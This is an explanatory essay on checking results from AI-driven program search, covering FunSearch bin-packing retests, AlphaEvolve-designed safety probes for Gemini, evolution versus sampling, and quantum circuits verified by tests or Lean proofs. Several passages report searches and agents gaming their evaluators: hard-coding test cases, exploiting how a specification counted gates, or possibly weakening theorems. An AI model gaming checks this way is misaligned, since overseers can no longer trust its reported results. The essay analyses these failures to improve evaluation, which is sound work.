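Restricting edits also does not prevent exploits in the part that the search may change. The `LongList` trick worked even though AlphaEvolve could not edit the evaluator, and Bérczi's early ranking functions read the clock through features they were allowed to use. FunSearch's cap set skeleton avoids such exploits by accepting only priorities from the evolved function and building the set itself.

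### Several scores and adversarial tests

An evaluator can use one score to guide the search and another to decide whether a result counts. One participant in the AlphaEvolve study wanted to cut all the edges of a shape with as few flat slices as possible. The number of slices rarely changed, so it gave the search little guidance. The developers suggested partial credit with a high penalty for missed edges, but the participant warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." A second score computed only for valid constructions solves this problem, because the search can still pass through invalid ones without anyone mistaking them for results.

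Cheng and colleagues also favor giving invalid programs a reduced score instead of zero, since they may contain useful ideas. Poudel and colleagues instead treat a program that keeps too many tokens as having no valid output. Partial credit is safe only if the penalty for breaking a rule is larger than the gain. With a penalty of 10 points, the program that kept the whole cache would have scored 85.6, still higher than the 84.6 of the researchers' own best method.

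Tests designed to break a program can catch exploits that ordinary inputs miss. In the task of spreading a model's experts over several chips, the search achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of experts no weight. Cheng and colleagues then required at least one copy of every expert. They recommend combining checks of correctness, efficiency and robustness with adversarial tests.

Such tests cover only the cases that someone has thought of. Whenever a ranking function passed too easily, Bérczi added harder shapes. One function had no violations on 71 shapes, but Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on it. The next test set had 100 shapes, including the counterexamples, and the search found a new function that passed all of them. This is better evidence, but the search optimized that function on those same 100 shapes.

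Adding more scores doesn't help if they all use the same data. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a coding system that reached 100 on every measure for 30 tasks, with all the code working and every attack blocked, while the unmodified system had a combined score of 46.7. The perfect result was an artifact, and in other runs the search repeatedly wrote details of the test cases into the program. The system now keeps security as a separate goal and measures it on data the search isn't optimizing against.

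### Conservative scoring

If an evaluator can't compute a score exactly, it can report a guaranteed lower bound. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the three-dimensional sofa by counting only the volume that provably stayed inside the corridor. For the 26 circles, an evaluator can subtract its tolerance from every radius before summing. A program can still gain a little by exploiting the tolerance, but its score is always the sum of the radii in a valid packing.

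It also helps if the evaluator calculates the score from the object itself and ignores what the program reports about it. In a packing example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), another paper by Bérczi, the evolved function returns only the circles' centers. The evaluator rejects malformed answers and computes the radius. It may also subtract a small penalty for numerical instability.

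That penalty guarantees a valid score only if someone has proved that it is larger than the possible error, for example with interval arithmetic. A very cautious score can hide real improvements or make the search prefer uninteresting solutions. Georgiev and colleagues saw the search drift towards stable, trivial solutions in some experiments and had to design the evaluator to avoid this. Conservative scoring also doesn't help if the evaluator measures the wrong property.

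### A final check by separate code

The defenses above operate during the search, which gives the search many chances to get past them. A final check runs after the search has finished, so the search can't adapt to the check's flaws. For example, Nagda and colleagues checked their final gadgets with a brute-force program, which a faulty shortcut in the evolved checkers could not affect.

A check for exploits needs separate code as well as more data. Poudel and colleagues' two flawed cache programs also scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, which was much larger than the sample used in the search, because the surrounding code still relied on the programs to respect the token limit.

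The final check will also get the wrong count if it receives the `LongList` itself, because calling `len` will again return 1,000. If it reads the points from a plain text file instead, it will count three, because the file contains only numbers and can't redefine a function. Ideally, a different person writes the final check, since one author may misread the problem the same way twice.

A fallible final check becomes less reliable if people keep using it until something passes. Suppose it wrongly accepts 1% of flawed results, and a user corrects the evaluator and restarts the search after each rejection. If all the results are flawed and the errors are independent, there is about a 39% chance that at least one of 50 passes. A sound check doesn't have this problem because it never accepts a false claim.

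## Retests on new data and against simpler methods

A score can drop on a retest even when nothing is wrong with the code, if the score is an estimate, for example of how well a packing rule will handle items that haven't arrived yet. Every estimate is partly luck, and a search that keeps the highest scores tends to favor the lucky ones.

### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a search produces 10,000 programs that each save 5%, and the evaluator adds a random error to each score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the largest will average about 3.85 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of one percentage point, the top-scoring program will therefore appear to save nearly 9%. When someone runs it again, its measured saving will average 5%. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

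The gap grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Equally good candidates | Average error in the top score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 |

Real programs differ in quality, so the top-scoring program is usually better than average as well as lucky. If quality varies as much as the error does, the top score among 10,000 programs is about 5.4 standard deviations of the error above the mean, and on average half of that lead comes from higher quality.

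Averaging four independent evaluations of each program halves the random error in its score. Testing the winner once on fresh data gives an unbiased estimate of its performance, but only if nobody selects again based on the result. If the top 100 programs are all tested on the fresh data and only the best result is reported, that result is again partly inflated by luck.

Luck can affect scores even when an evaluator always returns the same number for the same program. If it scores a packing rule on five fixed lists of items, the rule may happen to suit those lists, and the search can adapt the rule to their peculiarities. Testing the rule on new lists of the same kind reveals this. Lists of a different kind test the separate claim that the rule works more generally. FunSearch's packing rules did well on new lists of the same kind but mostly badly on lists of a different kind.

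### FunSearch's packing rules

In bin packing, items of various sizes have to go into as few bins of equal capacity as possible. In the online version, each item has to be placed before the next one arrives. One standard rule, first fit, uses the first bin with enough room. Another, best fit, uses the fullest bin that still has enough room.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues started from best fit and had FunSearch evolve the function that rates the bins for each new item. They used two kinds of items. The first comes from a benchmark collection called the OR-Library. Its sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and a bin holds 150. FunSearch trained on 20 generated lists of 120 items, and the team tested the result on four OR-Library datasets, OR1 to OR4, whose lists get progressively longer. In the second kind, sizes follow a Weibull distribution, which resembles many real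 scheduling problems. The sizes cluster around 40, a bin holds 100, and the training data was five lists of 5,000 items.

The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a lower bound on the number needed for the best possible packing. The bound assumes all the items are known in advance, so an online rule generally can't reach it.

| Test lists | FunSearch | Best fit | First fit |
|---|---|---|---|
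| OR1 | 5.30% | 5.81% | 6.42% |
| OR2 | 4.19% | 6.06% | 6.45% |
| OR3 | 3.11% | 5.37% | 5.74% |
| OR4 | 2.47% | 4.94% | 5.23% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 0.68% | 3.98% | 4.23% |
| Weibull, 10,000 items | 0.32% | 3.90% | 4.20% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 0.03% | 3.79% | 4.00% |

A list of 100,000 Weibull items needs roughly 40,000 bins, so best fit wastes about 1,500 bins and FunSearch's rule about 12.

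FunSearch's OR-Library rule works because no item is smaller than 20, which means a gap smaller than 20 stays empty. If an item of size 50 arrives and an open bin has 60 left, best fit puts it there and wastes the last 10. FunSearch's rule avoids leaving a gap of 8 to 21, so it puts the item elsewhere and saves the space of 60 for an item that fills it almost completely or a small item that leaves a usable gap.

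FunSearch's bin packing rule uses fewer bins than best fit only if enough items are still to come. In *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, Herrmann and Pallez (2025) found that best fit uses fewer bins on average when there are fewer than 90 items. On lists of 500 items, FunSearch's rule used 2.0% fewer bins than best fit.

### Other kinds of items

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested how far such rules generalize. They ran five rules written by language models, three of them from FunSearch, and five hand-designed rules on 6,064 lists from 12 datasets. Many of these datasets were meant for packing with all items known in advance, so the researchers shuffled the items.

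Best fit ranked first overall. The OR-Library rule ranked second, although it was never the sole winner on a dataset. FunSearch's Weibull rule was the worst of all ten on every dataset, including one whose item sizes follow a different Weibull distribution. It used an average of 113.21% more bins than the lower bound, compared with 5.85% more for best fit.

The OR-Library rule probably does reasonably well on other datasets because it turns into first fit, a standard rule. Its thresholds are fixed numbers, so in a dataset whose bins hold 500,000 or more, almost every gap is larger than 21, and the rule then takes the first bin with enough room.

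Sim and colleagues confirmed FunSearch's advantage on the original kinds of items. They got the same percentages on OR1 to OR4, and the Weibull rule used 0.69% extra bins on lists of 5,000 items and 0.37% on lists of 10,000. Romera-Paredes and colleagues' claim that the OR-Library rule generalizes to longer lists still holds, but their paper did not test whether it generalizes to other distributions.

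Sim and colleagues also tried to improve the constants in the evolved rules with a standard tuning program. The average results over the whole benchmark changed by at most 2.5%, and they suggest that the rules are too specialized for tuning to help. But they tuned each rule on five lists of the kind it had evolved on, so the experiment didn't test the effect of tuning on the other kinds.

The OR-Library rule also got worse with the new constants on OR4, an OR-Library dataset. It used 5.16% extra bins instead of 2.47%, and so did worse than best fit. Five lists were probably too few to distinguish good thresholds from ones that did well by chance.

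### A rule with two thresholds

Best fit is a weak baseline in one respect, because it ignores which item sizes are common, whereas the evolved rules were adapted to the common sizes in their training lists. Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier research on either of FunSearch's two distributions, so they had no specialized rule to compare with and designed one.

Herrmann and Pallez's rule has two thresholds, *a* and *b*. If placing an item would leave a gap of at most *a* in some bin, the item goes into the bin where the gap would be smallest. Otherwise it goes into a bin that would keep a gap of at least *b*, or into a new bin. They chose the thresholds separately for each distribution and varied how the rule picks among the bins with large gaps.

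| Items | Thresholds | Fewer bins than best fit | Fewer bins than FunSearch's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-Library sizes, 20 to 100 | *a* = 5, *b* = 24 | 2.71% | 0.71% |
| Weibull | *a* = 1, *b* = 21 | 3.39% | 0.12% |

The rule also beat the standard and evolved rules on the other uniform and Weibull distributions they tried, with new thresholds for each distribution. All their experiments, including tuning, take a few minutes on a laptop, while Sim and colleagues cite an estimate of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch experiment.

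The comparison has its own selection effect, because Herrmann and Pallez picked the best thresholds over 1,000 runs and don't describe a separate test set. A margin as small as 0.12% could therefore partly be luck, but the main finding, that a rule with two thresholds does about as well as the evolved code, does not depend on that margin. Like FunSearch's rule, the new rule wastes space when there are few items or the items are very small. With bins of capacity 150 and *b* = 24, it can use up to 19% more bins than necessary.

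It is harder to say how much credit FunSearch deserves. The two-threshold rule came out of studying FunSearch's programs, and Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing a better rule than best fit existed may have helped them. A similar hint let AlphaEvolve solve the Nikodym problem. But they could not find the idea by reading the Weibull program. One line subtracts the previous bin's rating from each bin's rating, and the program's effective threshold of about 21 appears nowhere in the code. Herrmann and Pallez found the threshold by comparing the program's choices with those of a simpler rule, item by item, a method that would also work on a program they could not read.

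They conclude that the evidence is too weak to call the bin-packing result a mathematical discovery. That judgment concerns how new and difficult the result was, and the measured savings are real either way.

### Probes for Gemini

In bin packing, most of the gain remained on new lists of the same kind. On a more complicated and noisier task at Google DeepMind, the test results were less impressive than the search scores.

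As a language model processes a prompt, it represents each token by a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to classify the prompt, for example by whether the user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Running it takes little extra compute because the model computes the activations anyway. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score for the token, and averages the scores over the prompt.

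Averaging token scores works badly on long prompts. If 20 tokens score 1 and all the others score 0, the average is 0.02 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 0.00002 for one of a million. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports that the simplest probe missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88%.

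AlphaEvolve started from the attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs in one large run. It independently arrived at a method the researchers had also developed, which uses the highest token scores instead of an average. The final design missed 4.8% of the attacks in long prompts. The table combines several kinds of error into one figure that weights a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

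| Probe | Test error |
|---|---|
| Attention probe, where the search started | 3.53% |
| AlphaEvolve, early in the run | 2.87% |
| AlphaEvolve, end of the run | 2.53% |
| The researchers' selected design | 2.64% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 2.38% |

The researchers estimate that AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between the attention probe and the best possible probe. However, the improvement was smaller than they expected from the validation error, the score that guided the search. They think a large early drop in that score came from "climbing randomness." Training starts from random numbers, so the same design can turn out better or worse by chance. For one design, the median of 100 starts had a test error of 3.1% and the best had 1.9%, a larger difference than AlphaEvolve's whole improvement. They reduced this noise by training each candidate from several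 starts.

Factors other than luck probably contributed too. The search minimized the largest of several weighted error rates, while the test figure is an average with different weights, so the best design for one may not be the best for the other. The test data also deliberately included kinds of prompts that the search had not used, such as known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards). The paper does not separate these effects.

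The long prompts are also not a clean test, because the search's validation score used some long-prompt data that the researchers otherwise reserved for evaluation. The researchers also tried the architecture on a different language model and on ordinary classification tasks, where it scored 0.9833 and the attention probe scored 0.9834, out of a perfect 1. The design therefore works elsewhere, but it has clearly outperformed its starting point only on the cyberattack data, where the biggest gain was on long prompts.

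The researchers advise starting with a small run, tracking measures that the search isn't optimizing, and finding out why those measures lag behind the optimized score before a longer run. This is sensible, but a measure that people consult between runs gradually becomes part of the search, so the final figure should come from data that nobody has looked at.

### Evolution and independent sampling

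A retest on new data can show that a program is good without showing that evolution was needed to find it. The simplest alternative is independent sampling, which uses the language model to generate many programs from the task description alone, without building on earlier ones, and keeps the best.

Comparing search methods fairly takes many runs, because the best of several noisy runs is usually better than a single run. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks with GPT-5 mini, making 40 separate runs of 200 steps for each combination. They then used the logs to calculate the expected best score for any smaller number of runs or steps.

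The ranking of the systems often depended on the number of runs. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud regions, the EvoX system had the lowest average score after one run but the highest after 40. On packing 26 circles, the expected sum of radii from a single EvoX run was about 2.614, below the pre-AlphaEvolve record of 2.634, while the best of 40 runs reached 2.636. If that packing passes a strict check, it is valid no matter how many other runs failed, but a paper that reports only the best run doesn't show how reliable the method is.

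A month later, the same team compared evolution with independent sampling in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), drawing 8,000 independent programs for each task. Researchers usually give both methods the same number of programs, but evolution's prompts contain earlier programs and grow during the run. An evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens and an independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000, so an equal number of programs gives evolution about six times as much computing.

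When both methods used the same number of tokens and programs that exploited the scorers were removed, evolution's lead over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In five of those 12, the two methods were within about 1% of each other, and in one, sampling was slightly ahead, though by less than the uncertainty. Evolution won clearly only on the Heilbronn triangle problem, by 23% to 28%. The table gives evolution's best score divided by sampling's, with the range across the three systems.

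| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | not run |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | not run |
| Sending data between cloud regions | 0.99–1.05 | not run | 1.53–1.59 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | not run | 1.15–1.25 |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | not run | 1.06–1.15 |

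With Gemini (last column), evolution won by more than 5% in all nine combinations. This weakens the case against evolution and shows that its value depends on the model as well as the task. The models tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the results for and against evolution may not carry over to the strongest models.

A ratio of 1.04 can also be a large difference to a researcher trying to set a record. If evolution reached 2.636 on circle packing, that ratio means sampling reached only about 2.53. AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on this problem was about 0.04%, a hundredth of the gap between evolution and sampling.

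Oved and colleagues point out that their budgets also favored sampling. The comparison stopped when the 8,000 samples ran out, after 28 to 48 million tokens, about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used in total. At that point evolution's scores were still rising, while doubling the number of samples had added nothing on circle packing and 3.63% on the cloud task. Sampling might therefore look better than evolution only on small budgets.

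These comparisons test how much the evolutionary search contributes and whether it is worth using. They don't affect whether an exactly checked result is true. If independent sampling had produced FunSearch's 512-vector cap set, the set and its proof would be the same. Comparison with a simpler method matters more for a bin-packing rule or a probe, because "better than best fit" is part of the claim, and the claim is less significant if a two-threshold rule does just as well.

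### When a held-out test helps

A held-out test, an evaluation on data that the search never used, is informative when a claim covers more cases than the evaluator examined. For example, a packing rule has to work on future items, and a probe has to work on future prompts. The test data should match the claim. If a warehouse's items always come in the same range of sizes, a packing rule for it should be tested on new lists of such items, and the Weibull rule's failure on other datasets would not matter. A general replacement for best fit should be tested on many kinds of lists.

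A retest on new data is unnecessary when the evaluator has already checked everything the claim refers to. A cap set has no unseen inputs, since the claim is only about the vectors in it. FunSearch needed luck to find its cap set of size 512, but the set is valid regardless. A second checker can still catch a bug in the first, but it checks the same vectors.

The same problem can involve both kinds of claim. If a company knows all the items in one shipment, it can try thousands of rules on that list and use the packing with the fewest bins. The bin count is exact, and it does no harm if the winning rule was just lucky. If the company then adopts that rule for next month's shipments, it needs to test the rule on new data.

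Programs that are supposed to produce a construction for every size fall in between. Testing them on new sizes can expose a failure, as it did for the Olympiad tilings, but a proof is needed to show that they work for every size.

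## Quantum circuits checked by tests and by proofs

In two studies from autumn 2026, AI agents designed more efficient circuits for quantum computers. Researchers at Anthropic, Harvard University and QuEra Computing relied mainly on tests to check the circuits, while Google DeepMind and Google Quantum AI required a machine-checked proof of every result.

### Qubits and expensive gates

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Three qubits can combine all eight strings from 000 to 111, and describing their state takes one number, called an amplitude, for each string. The squared size of an amplitude is the probability that a measurement returns its string. Forty qubits have about a trillion amplitudes. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (Khattar, Rubin and colleagues,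 2026) states that checking a general quantum circuit on a classical computer becomes infeasible above roughly forty qubits.

A circuit is a sequence of gates that each act on a few qubits. The controlled-NOT gate flips one qubit if another is 1. The Toffoli gate flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1. The T gate leaves a 0 alone and rotates the phase of a 1 (the angle of its amplitude) by an eighth of a turn. On machines that correct their own errors, Toffoli and T gates take far more resources than controlled-NOTs, so researchers usually count only Toffoli and T gates. Khattar and colleagues count a Toffoli gate as four T gates.

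Today's hardware can't run the circuits in these studies. In the Google study, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) write that many promising applications need thousands of error-corrected qubits and between a billion and a quadrillion operations. Early error-corrected machines should be able to run about a million. Better circuits narrow this gap without changing the hardware. For example, the estimated number of Toffoli gates needed to simulate FeMoco, a cluster of atoms in an enzyme that helps turn nitrogen into ammonia, fell from about 50 trillion in 2017 to 340 million after eight years of work by many groups.

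### Testing a quantum circuit on an ordinary computer

In the Anthropic study, the language model Claude Mythos 5 received plain-language descriptions of eight routines used in chemistry, optimization, number theory and other fields. It wrote circuits as Python programs, and an evaluator tested each one and scored it by the number of qubits times the number of Toffoli gates. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that seven of the eight designs needed fewer qubits and fewer gates than the best published ones. No person intervened between rounds, except that the researchers occasionally prompted the model to search more broadly because it tended to return to well-known approaches.

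The researchers picked routines that an ordinary computer can test efficiently, as Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) explains. Khattar and colleagues explain why this works for a family they call kickmix circuits, which use only reversible logic such as Toffoli gates, phase changes, and measurements that clean up temporary data. Given a single bit string as input, a kickmix circuit never creates a superposition. Each gate turns one string into one string, perhaps with a new phase, so a simulator needs only one bit per qubit and a running total for the phase.

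If such tests show that a circuit is right on every string, it is also right on every superposition, because quantum circuits act on each string in a superposition as they would on that string alone. For example, if a circuit turns 00 into 00 and 11 into 10, it turns an equal superposition of 00 and 11 into an equal superposition of 00 and 10.

Checking the output string is not enough, however, because a wrong phase or leftover data in a scratch qubit can ruin the rest of a quantum algorithm even if the output is right for every string. Khattar and colleagues' simulator therefore also checks the phase and confirms that every scratch qubit has returned to 0. If a circuit discards a scratch qubit that still holds a 1, the simulator flips the phase at random, so the run fails half the time. For a routine that involves 1/√*x*, their checker runs each of the 3,133,452 possible inputs 64 times.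 An input that triggers this flaw would pass all 64 runs with a probability of about 1 in 18 quintillion.

When there are too many inputs to try, the checker samples them. To prevent anyone from tailoring a circuit to the tests, Khattar and colleagues generate the inputs from a digital fingerprint of the circuit file combined with a secret value, so any change to the circuit changes the tests. An earlier public competition used fast tests of this type for circuits relevant to breaking cryptography. Its more than 100 participants, most without a background in quantum computing, used AI coding agents to roughly halve the number of Toffoli gates.

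### A decoder that fails once in 10,000 runs

One of Claude's designs uses fewer qubits by allowing failures on a few inputs. It is a Reed–Solomon decoder, which works out the errors in damaged data, for an optimization algorithm called decoded quantum interferometry. The algorithm searches for a polynomial whose values fall into as many given sets as possible. In the process, it creates a superposition of many error patterns together with the symptoms they cause. The decoder has to compute each pattern from its symptoms so that the circuit can erase the pattern.

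The decoder also needs temporary workspace, and the amount depends on the input. The earlier design reserved 665 qubits for the worst case, and Claude's reserves 19. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Rewriting The Quantum Race Before The Hardware Is Ready* stresses that this is only the workspace, not the whole computer's memory. In about 403 million simulated runs, roughly 1 in 10,000 needed more than 19 qubits and could not finish.

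That is about 40,000 failures, so chance would change the count by only about 200, or half a percent. A larger source of uncertainty is that the simulated inputs may not resemble those in the real algorithm, and the rate holds only for the distribution the researchers studied.

It isn't obvious that a small failure rate on single strings means a small error on a superposition, because one run of the circuit involves all the strings at once. Khattar and colleagues prove a bound on this error for kickmix circuits. Let ε be the probability that the circuit fails on a random string, where each string's probability is the square of its amplitude. The argument has four steps:

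1. Split the input state into the strings on which the circuit fails and the rest. On the rest, the circuit does exactly what an ideal one would do.
2. The length of a state vector is the square root of its total probability, so the failing part has length √ε. The real and the ideal circuit each turn it into a vector of the same length, and two such vectors are at most 2√ε apart.
3. The complete output states are therefore also at most 2√ε apart, which means that their overlap is at least 1 − 2ε, where 1 would be a perfect match.
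4. It follows that the probability of any measurement result differs between the two circuits by at most 2√ε.

The proof assumes that the circuit never turns two different inputs into the same output. With ε equal to 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.02, or two percentage points. If a perfect decoder led to a good polynomial in 50% of runs, one with this failure rate would do so in at least 48%, and the user would need at most about 2.08 runs on average instead of 2. A decoder failure can't cause a bad polynomial to be mistaken for a good one, because an ordinary computer can count how many of the polynomial's values fall into the given sets.

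The bound gives no guarantee for an algorithm that succeeds in less than 2% of runs even with a perfect decoder. It also grows with repeated use, since the errors can add up. After 50 uses in one computation, it reaches 50 × 0.02 = 1 and no longer rules out any result. According to *Claude Mythos 5 самостоятельно разработал квантовые схемы* (2026), a Russian news report, the researchers say the decoder's failure rate is within the error that this task can tolerate.

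### The formula that Claude formalized

The longest search concerned adding points on an elliptic curve, a step in quantum attacks on some kinds of cryptography. Division modulo a large prime uses most of the circuit's resources. A classical method called divsteps divides in many small steps, each of which depends on a condition. Quantum circuits must be able to run backwards to clear their temporary data, so earlier designs stored the outcome of each condition.

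Sometimes a circuit doesn't need to record whether the original number was odd. For example, suppose it halves the numbers 0 to 6, with arithmetic that wraps around at 7. It divides even numbers by 2, and adds 7 to odd numbers before dividing them by 2. The even numbers 0, 2, 4 and 6 become 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 become 4, 5 and 6. A result of 4 or more therefore always comes from an odd number.

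Over 53 hours, Claude found a much more complicated rule of this type for divsteps. Tuổi Trẻ's *Claude giúp máy tính lượng tử giảm hàng triệu cổng tính toán* reports that Claude's first rules worked on small numbers but failed on 256-bit numbers. An evaluator that tried only small cases would have accepted them. The final rule passed large-scale simulations, and Claude also formalized it in Lean.

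That proof covers the mathematical rule but not the whole circuit, so only the tests guard against a mistake in translating the rule into gates. Dividing the checks this way is sensible because the rule has to hold for far more numbers than anyone can sample, while a translation mistake would probably show up in the first few test runs.

Tuổi Trẻ gives the size of one of Claude's designs and of two earlier ones. The last column multiplies the two counts.

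| Design | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Qubits × gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 838 | 69.53 million | 58.3 billion |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 935 | 4.01 million | 3.7 billion |
| Schrottenloher | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 2.7 billion |

The often-repeated claim of 17 times fewer gates for 12% more qubits compares the first two rows. Schrottenloher's older circuit has a lower product of qubits and gates than Claude's. Claude's circuit would still be the better choice for a machine with 1,000 qubits, and it belongs to a family of designs with different balances between qubits and gates.

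### Specifications and proofs in Lean

In the Google study, a person first writes a Lean file specifying what the program must do and how to count its cost. The file contains gaps for the number of extra qubits, the circuit, its claimed cost, and the proofs that the circuit is correct and costs no more than claimed. Teams of agents running Gemini 4 fill these gaps. Because an agent might weaken the theorem or add an axiom, a separate verifier runs comparator on every submission.

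The proofs use Hoare logic, a method for reasoning about programs. A claim has three parts: a condition that holds before the program runs, the program, and a condition that holds afterwards. The proof works backwards from the end. Suppose a circuit should swap two bits *a* and *b*, which start with the values *A* and *B*. Three controlled-NOT gates do this, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two bits differ and 0 if they are equal:

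```
b := a ⊕ b
a := a ⊕ b
b := a ⊕ b
```

At the end we need *a* = *B* and *b* = *A*. The last gate replaces *b* with *a* ⊕ *b*, so before it we need *a* = *B* and *a* ⊕ *b* = *A*. The second gate replaces *a* with *a* ⊕ *b*, so before it we need *a* ⊕ *b* = *B* and *a* = *A*, since (*a* ⊕ *b*) ⊕ *b* = *a*. The first gate replaces *b* with *a* ⊕ *b*, so before it we need *b* = *B* and *a* = *A*, which is how the bits started. This proves that the circuit swaps any two bits, without testing any of the four inputs.

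In the quantum version, a state satisfies a condition to a degree between 0 and 1. A qubit in an equal mix of 0 and 1 satisfies "the qubit is 1" to degree 1/2. The backward steps work with these degrees, and the logic can handle loops and decisions that depend on measurements. Shirobokov and colleagues had to build this logic in Lean from scratch, because Lean's existing tools for program verification assume a mathematical structure that quantum conditions lack. Their library also adds up the gates in a circuit. When a measurement decides between two branches, it counts the branch with more gates.

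The table shows four of the five tasks. Cost here is the number of qubits times the number of T gates.

| Task | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcsine, a function used to load numbers into a quantum state | over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | over 290 times |
| How fusion fuel slows down a fast helium nucleus | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Motion of electrons and nuclei in a light-sensitive molecule | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.2 times |
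| Energies of an enzyme that breaks down medicines | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 times |

The fifth task was to search a list with several queries at once. To find all the marked items, the new method needs up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries. Tests on particular lengths could not establish this result, because it concerns long lists in general.

Proof contributed little to the largest reduction, which was for arcsine. The agents first considered only kickmix circuits, which they could test in seconds, and brought the total down to 4.15 × 10⁵, about 260 times below the earlier figure. Shirobokov and colleagues then allowed gates that make a circuit hard to check outside Lean, and the agents found a more efficient way to look up coefficients, which reduced the total by a further 11%.

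In the fusion task, the specification requires the circuit to be accurate only for states that electrons can actually be in, and at most two electrons can share a point in space. The main saving came from using this limit, which cut the number of repeated steps by a factor of 12.8 but made each step use 1.42 times as many resources. Like Claude's decoder, the new circuit saves resources by giving up accuracy on inputs that don't matter. Here, though, the excluded inputs are physically impossible, and the proof covers all the others.

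### What each method leaves unchecked

The first study's results have the usual limits of sampled tests and also depend on the simulator being correct. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) points out that a classical computer can often check circuits exactly without simulating a quantum state, for instance with linear algebra on 0s and 1s.

In the second study, a pass proves that the circuit meets the specification on every input the specification covers. This makes tests unnecessary, but someone still has to make sure that the specification matches what people intend, as with the formal Navier–Stokes statement. Shirobokov and colleagues encountered loopholes, including one in which agents exploited the way the specification counted Toffoli gates to lower the score without improving the circuit. The proofs were valid, so no checker could have caught the problem,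 and the researchers had to revise the specification.

*Lean-QuantumAlg* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to get a circuit's or algorithm's resource use wrong. An AI agent could prove that the swap circuit works, then justify the claim that it uses three gates by proving that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1, which is true but unrelated to the circuit. It could also declare a subroutine that needs many gates to be a single gate, or leave out the repeated runs that an algorithm needs. The framework makes Lean derive correctness and resource use from the same execution.

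A person still has to read the specification, but it is much shorter than the proof. For a quantum attack on a widely used elliptic curve, Zhang and colleagues' code and the library modules it draws on come to 309,481 lines. About 280 of these need human review if the reviewer trusts the framework, and about 4,400 if not. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured length and not difficulty, so the lines left for review may be the hardest to judge.

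Neither tests nor proofs check the earlier cost used to claim a reduction. For the enzyme, Shirobokov and colleagues applied recent improvements to the best published design before comparing, which roughly halved its cost. Compared with the published figure, the reduction would have been about 5-fold instead of 2.5-fold. The Anthropic study's largest reduction is more than 9,100-fold, for a decoder whose qubit count fell from about 190,000 to 2,395, so its gate count must have fallen about 115-fold. The reported 12-fold cut in gates for the Reed–Solomon decoder must therefore refer to a different baseline or a different decoder.

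### Speed and scope

Tests are fast enough to guide a search through many candidates. On one processor core, Khattar and colleagues' simulator checks an 86-million-gate decoder circuit on 102,400 inputs in 150 seconds. With no failures, they can conclude that the failure rate is below 0.1%, with less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of a wrong verdict. The 3/*n* rule would give a limit about 30 times lower, but with a 5% chance of a wrong verdict.

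A proof requires more work for each new idea, because the agents have to justify the change as well as make it. This extra work seems to matter, since the team on the arcsine task chose to use tests for as long as the circuits allowed. But proofs made it easier to share work, because each team could build on another's circuit without reviewing it. Seven teams of agents took part in the light-sensitive molecule task, and the lead changed eight times after the first team's initial run. A proof that one proposed shortcut could not work also stopped two other teams' proposals.

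Proof can also check circuits that create superpositions partway through, as those in the fusion and chemistry simulations do. Tests on single strings can't check these circuits, which have hundreds or thousands of qubits, and Shirobokov and colleagues consider formal proof essential for them. Khattar and colleagues instead test only the most resource-intensive kickmix part of an algorithm and use formulas for the resources the rest needs.

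### Proved costs are still estimates

Both studies optimize a proxy for the time and equipment that a real computation would take. Those also depend on how the qubits are connected, how the machine schedules its gates and how it corrects errors. Shirobokov and colleagues prove their gate counts, but they point out that early machines will probably be shorter of qubits than of gates, which would make the simple product a poor guide. On machines that can run many T gates at once, the number of successive layers of T gates may matter more than the total. Only runs on hardware, such as those of AlphaEvolve's circuits on Google's Willow processor, can show how well an estimate predicts performance.

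The two studies also can't show which method finds better circuits, because they used different models, tasks, budgets and baselines. A fair experiment would use tasks that allow both kinds of check, such as arcsine and the Reed–Solomon decoder, and give the same model the same computing budget for each. Several runs would get test results as feedback, and several others would have to supply proofs. Researchers would then recheck all the final circuits with independent code and record how many were wrong. They would also count the hours people spent writing and repairing the evaluators and specifications, since a method with a short search may still need a month of expert preparation.

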